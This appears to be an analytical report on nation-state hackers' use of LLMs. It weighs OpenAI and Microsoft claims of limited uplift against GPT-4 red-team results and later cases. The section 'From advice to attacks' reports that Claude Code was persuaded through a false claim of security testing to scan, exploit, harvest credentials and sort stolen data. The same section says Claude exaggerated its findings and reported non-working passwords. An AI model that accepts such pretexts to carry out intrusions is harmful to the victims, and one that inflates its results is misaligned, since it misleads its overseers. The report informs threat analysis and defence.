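OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 offers "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks beyond what attackers can already do with public, non-AI tools. Microsoft wrote that Charcoal Typhoon's behaviour suggested "a limited exploration" of how LLMs could help its technical operations. Microsoft had found no "significant attacks" using the models that it and OpenAI monitored closely, and no particularly novel techniques. Tom Burt likened the hackers to ordinary users and told Satter that neither company had seen cyber spies make any breakthroughs.

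OpenAI was judging what its model could do, while Microsoft's "limited exploration" describes how much the group had tried it out. A group can explore very little and still find something useful. Microsoft's statement about attacks concerns results, but the company didn't explain what it would count as significant. None of the statements compares Charcoal Typhoon's work with and without a model.

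OpenAI's verdict also depends mostly on earlier tests of GPT-4 rather than on what the five groups did. In the line under the post's title, OpenAI presents the models' limited capabilities as something that "our findings show". Further down, it attributes that conclusion to the tests and says only that the groups' activities are consistent with it. Those activities would also be consistent with a more useful model that the groups had only just started using.

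### The GPT-4 tests

OpenAI described the tests in a safety report included in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50 from many fields. Cybersecurity specialists tried to use the model to find and assess software flaws and to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Testers also compared it with existing tools for phishing and choosing targets. The experts had access to early versions, including one with minimal safeguards, so refusals were less likely to hide what the model could do.

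| Task | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Explaining software flaws | Worked for some flaws, if the code was short enough for the model to take in at once |
| Finding new flaws | Less effective than existing tools |
| Writing exploits | Poor |
| Reconnaissance and moving around a network | No improvement on existing tools |
| Listing people to target | Struggled to get the facts right |
| Drafting phishing messages | Realistic, if the tester supplied background on the target |
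| Reading logs and summarising stolen data | Possibly faster |

One tester used GPT-4 in an ordinary phishing workflow to draft emails to a particular company's employees. OpenAI concluded that the model was not vastly better at cybersecurity than earlier LLMs but continued a trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps of a successful cyberattack".

When OpenAI summarised the tests in February 2024, it considered only what attackers could achieve with GPT-4 "beyond what is already achievable". By that standard, a group that used the model to do its usual work in half the time would have gained nothing.

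The cybersecurity section of the report gives no scores or times, so readers can't tell how large any of the differences were. OpenAI came closer to measuring uplift in its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testers researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with traditional search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making the information less accurate. It was less reliable when they asked for long, detailed instructions. The models may have similarly sped up Charcoal Typhoon's research on companies and security tools. The result may not apply to all reconnaissance, though, because a chatbot can't inspect a victim's machines directly, as a network scanner can.

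The tests probably also missed some of the benefit to foreign hackers. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Someone who writes phishing emails in English to English speakers learns little about how much the model would help a Chinese speaker write to a Thai or French official. OpenAI also noted that GPT-4 performed worse in some languages, so the benefit would have depended on the victim's language.

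### Likely gains, task by task

The rough estimates below, one for each kind of task, are inferred from the test results and the group's record. They assume that the people using the accounts worked at i-Soon.

The models probably helped the group's research by saving time. The group had been finding victims and learning to use security tools for years before ChatGPT existed. A chatbot can save someone from reading a long manual, but the manual was already available.

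Scripting was probably similar. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, i-Soon had a "Technology Research and Development Center" and sold software for attacking Gmail, Android, Windows, Macintosh and Linux systems. A firm like that employs people who can fix a broken script without help. A new recruit would have gained more from a model than an experienced programmer would.

The commands for use inside a victim's system are harder to judge because Microsoft said little about them. The GPT-4 testers found the model no better than existing tools for navigating a network. The model could have corrected the Linux commands that failed in the 2021 university break-in, but the intruders solved that problem on their own.

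How much an LLM could help with phishing depends on what had been stopping the attackers. In the failed 2018 attempt on the Commerce Department, a better-written email might have persuaded more people to type their passwords into the fake sign-in page, but a password alone doesn't get past multi-factor authentication. i-Soon's own software could sometimes bypass that defence. Prosecutors allege that around the same year, the police used i-Soon's Gmail tool, which worked without an LLM, to break into the work email of an employee at a Manhattan newspaper.

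A model could have helped most with conversation. Chatting with a target before sending a link, as i-Soon's rules required, takes time and skill if the target speaks French or Nepali. Translation software could already turn a Chinese sentence into passable French, but an LLM can also adjust the tone, explain a joke and suggest a reply that a polite colleague might send. This would let one employee keep up more conversations, in more languages, with less risk of an odd phrase giving them away.

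If these conversations took 40% of a campaign's labour instead of the 10% in the earlier example, halving the work on them would save 20% of the total. The real share is unknown. It is also uncertain whether the group used the models for these conversations, because Microsoft's mention of translation may be a stock definition.

Models may also have saved time in analysing stolen data. i-Soon sold analysis of the inboxes it broke into, and the GPT-4 testers thought the model might speed up summarising data from an attack. That could help an employee with thousands of stolen emails in Thai. But neither OpenAI nor Microsoft reported that Charcoal Typhoon used a model this way, and the group may have been reluctant to paste a customer's secrets into an American website.

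The models probably saved the group some time on routine work and may have let it write convincingly to a wider range of people. No public evidence suggests that they gave it a new way to break into computers.

### How far to trust the verdict

The companies could see what the group asked and what the models answered. To know how much the answers helped, they would also have needed to trace the scripts and messages to the victims and work out what the group would have done without the models. If they did this, they published none of it. Their assessment also covered only the use they had detected.

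Microsoft and OpenAI both had a commercial interest in the answer to how much the models helped. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI (Bajak, 2024, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI*, Associated Press), and either company would have found it awkward to announce that its product had made Chinese spies much more dangerous.

But Microsoft also sells security products, and frightening threats help to sell them. In the same post, it promoted one of these products, Copilot for Security, an AI tool for defenders. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran who co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, complained to Bajak that Microsoft was selling defences against a problem it was helping to create, and asked why it didn't build more secure models instead.

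There are still good reasons to believe the companies. They could have closed the accounts quietly and avoided the criticism that publishing the list brought. The tasks they described were ordinary ones that GPT-4 could do, and the testers had found it bad at the more dangerous ones. Their conclusion is also modest, since the models could have been of some use to the group while leaving an already capable group about as capable as before.

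Bajak wrote that Iran and North Korea were the main users, and that Russia and China used the models "to a lesser extent". That would support the idea that Charcoal Typhoon was a light user, but neither company's post ranks the groups.

None of the outside experts he quoted disputed that the benefit had been small so far. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security firm Tenable, was not surprised by the news and said the decision "was made when Pandora's Box was opened". Edward Amoroso, a New York University professor and former security chief at AT&T, thought LLMs might pose no obvious immediate threat but expected them to eventually become "one of the most powerful weapons in every nation-state military's offense".

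OpenAI similarly limited its verdict to its "current models". That verdict was based on tests of a model that finished training in August 2022, and the abilities the testers found lacking have improved a great deal since.

### From advice to attacks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The attackers were using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can run commands and use other software instead of only answering questions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how an attack worked:

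1. A person chose the target and persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing defences.
2. Claude scanned the target's systems, found a flaw and wrote an exploit for it.
3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude got in, collected passwords and tried them on other machines. A person had to approve their use.
5. Claude searched the databases and sorted what it found by its value as intelligence, and a person decided what to take.

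In one example, finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of work by Claude and two to ten minutes of work by a person. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If people did only the remaining 10% to 20%, the same staff could in principle have handled five to ten times as many targets. That would be a much larger gain than saving 5% on a campaign by writing lures faster.

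The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude made mistakes that people had to catch. It often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude mainly did the work of operating the attackers' tools, which were overwhelmingly open-source security tools, much as Charcoal Typhoon had used commodity ones.

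Companies have disagreed about how common this has become. In March 2026 Microsoft published *AI as tradecraft*, a report on the use of AI at every stage of an attack, from research to handling stolen data. It found that most malicious use still consisted of producing text, code or media, with people choosing the goals and targets. After a break-in, attackers mostly used AI as a research assistant, to make sense of an unfamiliar network or fix a broken tool. This is close to the most plausible reading of what Microsoft had said about Charcoal Typhoon's commands.

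Microsoft called AI a "force multiplier" and said it had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, mainly because the agents were unreliable. But some of its evidence was old. Microsoft had already reported its example of research into software flaws, Emerald Sleet's interest in Follina, in February 2024.

Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. By September, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its latest collection of cases. Anthropic had picked the most notable cases, so this doesn't mean that most hackers work this way. It also said that the attacks used familiar methods, such as exploiting stolen passwords and unpatched devices, but that their cost had changed.

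One of those cases shows how much the need for expertise has fallen. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that probably worked from Changsha and included two undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws, or zero-days, in security products. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. GPT-4's testers had found that model worse than existing tools at this task, and i-Soon had used its supposed stock of zero-days as a selling point.

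### Later Chinese cases

Several other reports from 2026 involve suspected Chinese hackers. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June, researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding attack scripts, operators' logs and victims' source code. The attackers had used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to rework exploits, devise ways around defences and create phishing pages. They stole employees' data from a Thai government system and also attacked targets in Taiwan and Afghanistan.

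In October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described attacks on several high-value targets by a group using ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking tool, along with DeepSeek and another company's LLM. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using the same tool to breach several US government agencies. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the breaches reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Bosch's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (2026) also includes the Department of Agriculture among the breached agencies.

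Nobody has publicly linked Charcoal Typhoon to any of these cases, and no AI company appears to have named it in a report on misuse since February 2024. The Hunt.io case most closely resembles its past work, since Taiwan and Thailand were both among its usual targets, but other Chinese groups target them too. Anthropic places GTG-10007 in a different province from i-Soon's base in Chengdu. CrowdStrike uses the name Aquatic Panda for the group that overlaps with Charcoal Typhoon, so it evidently considers Vapor Panda a different group.
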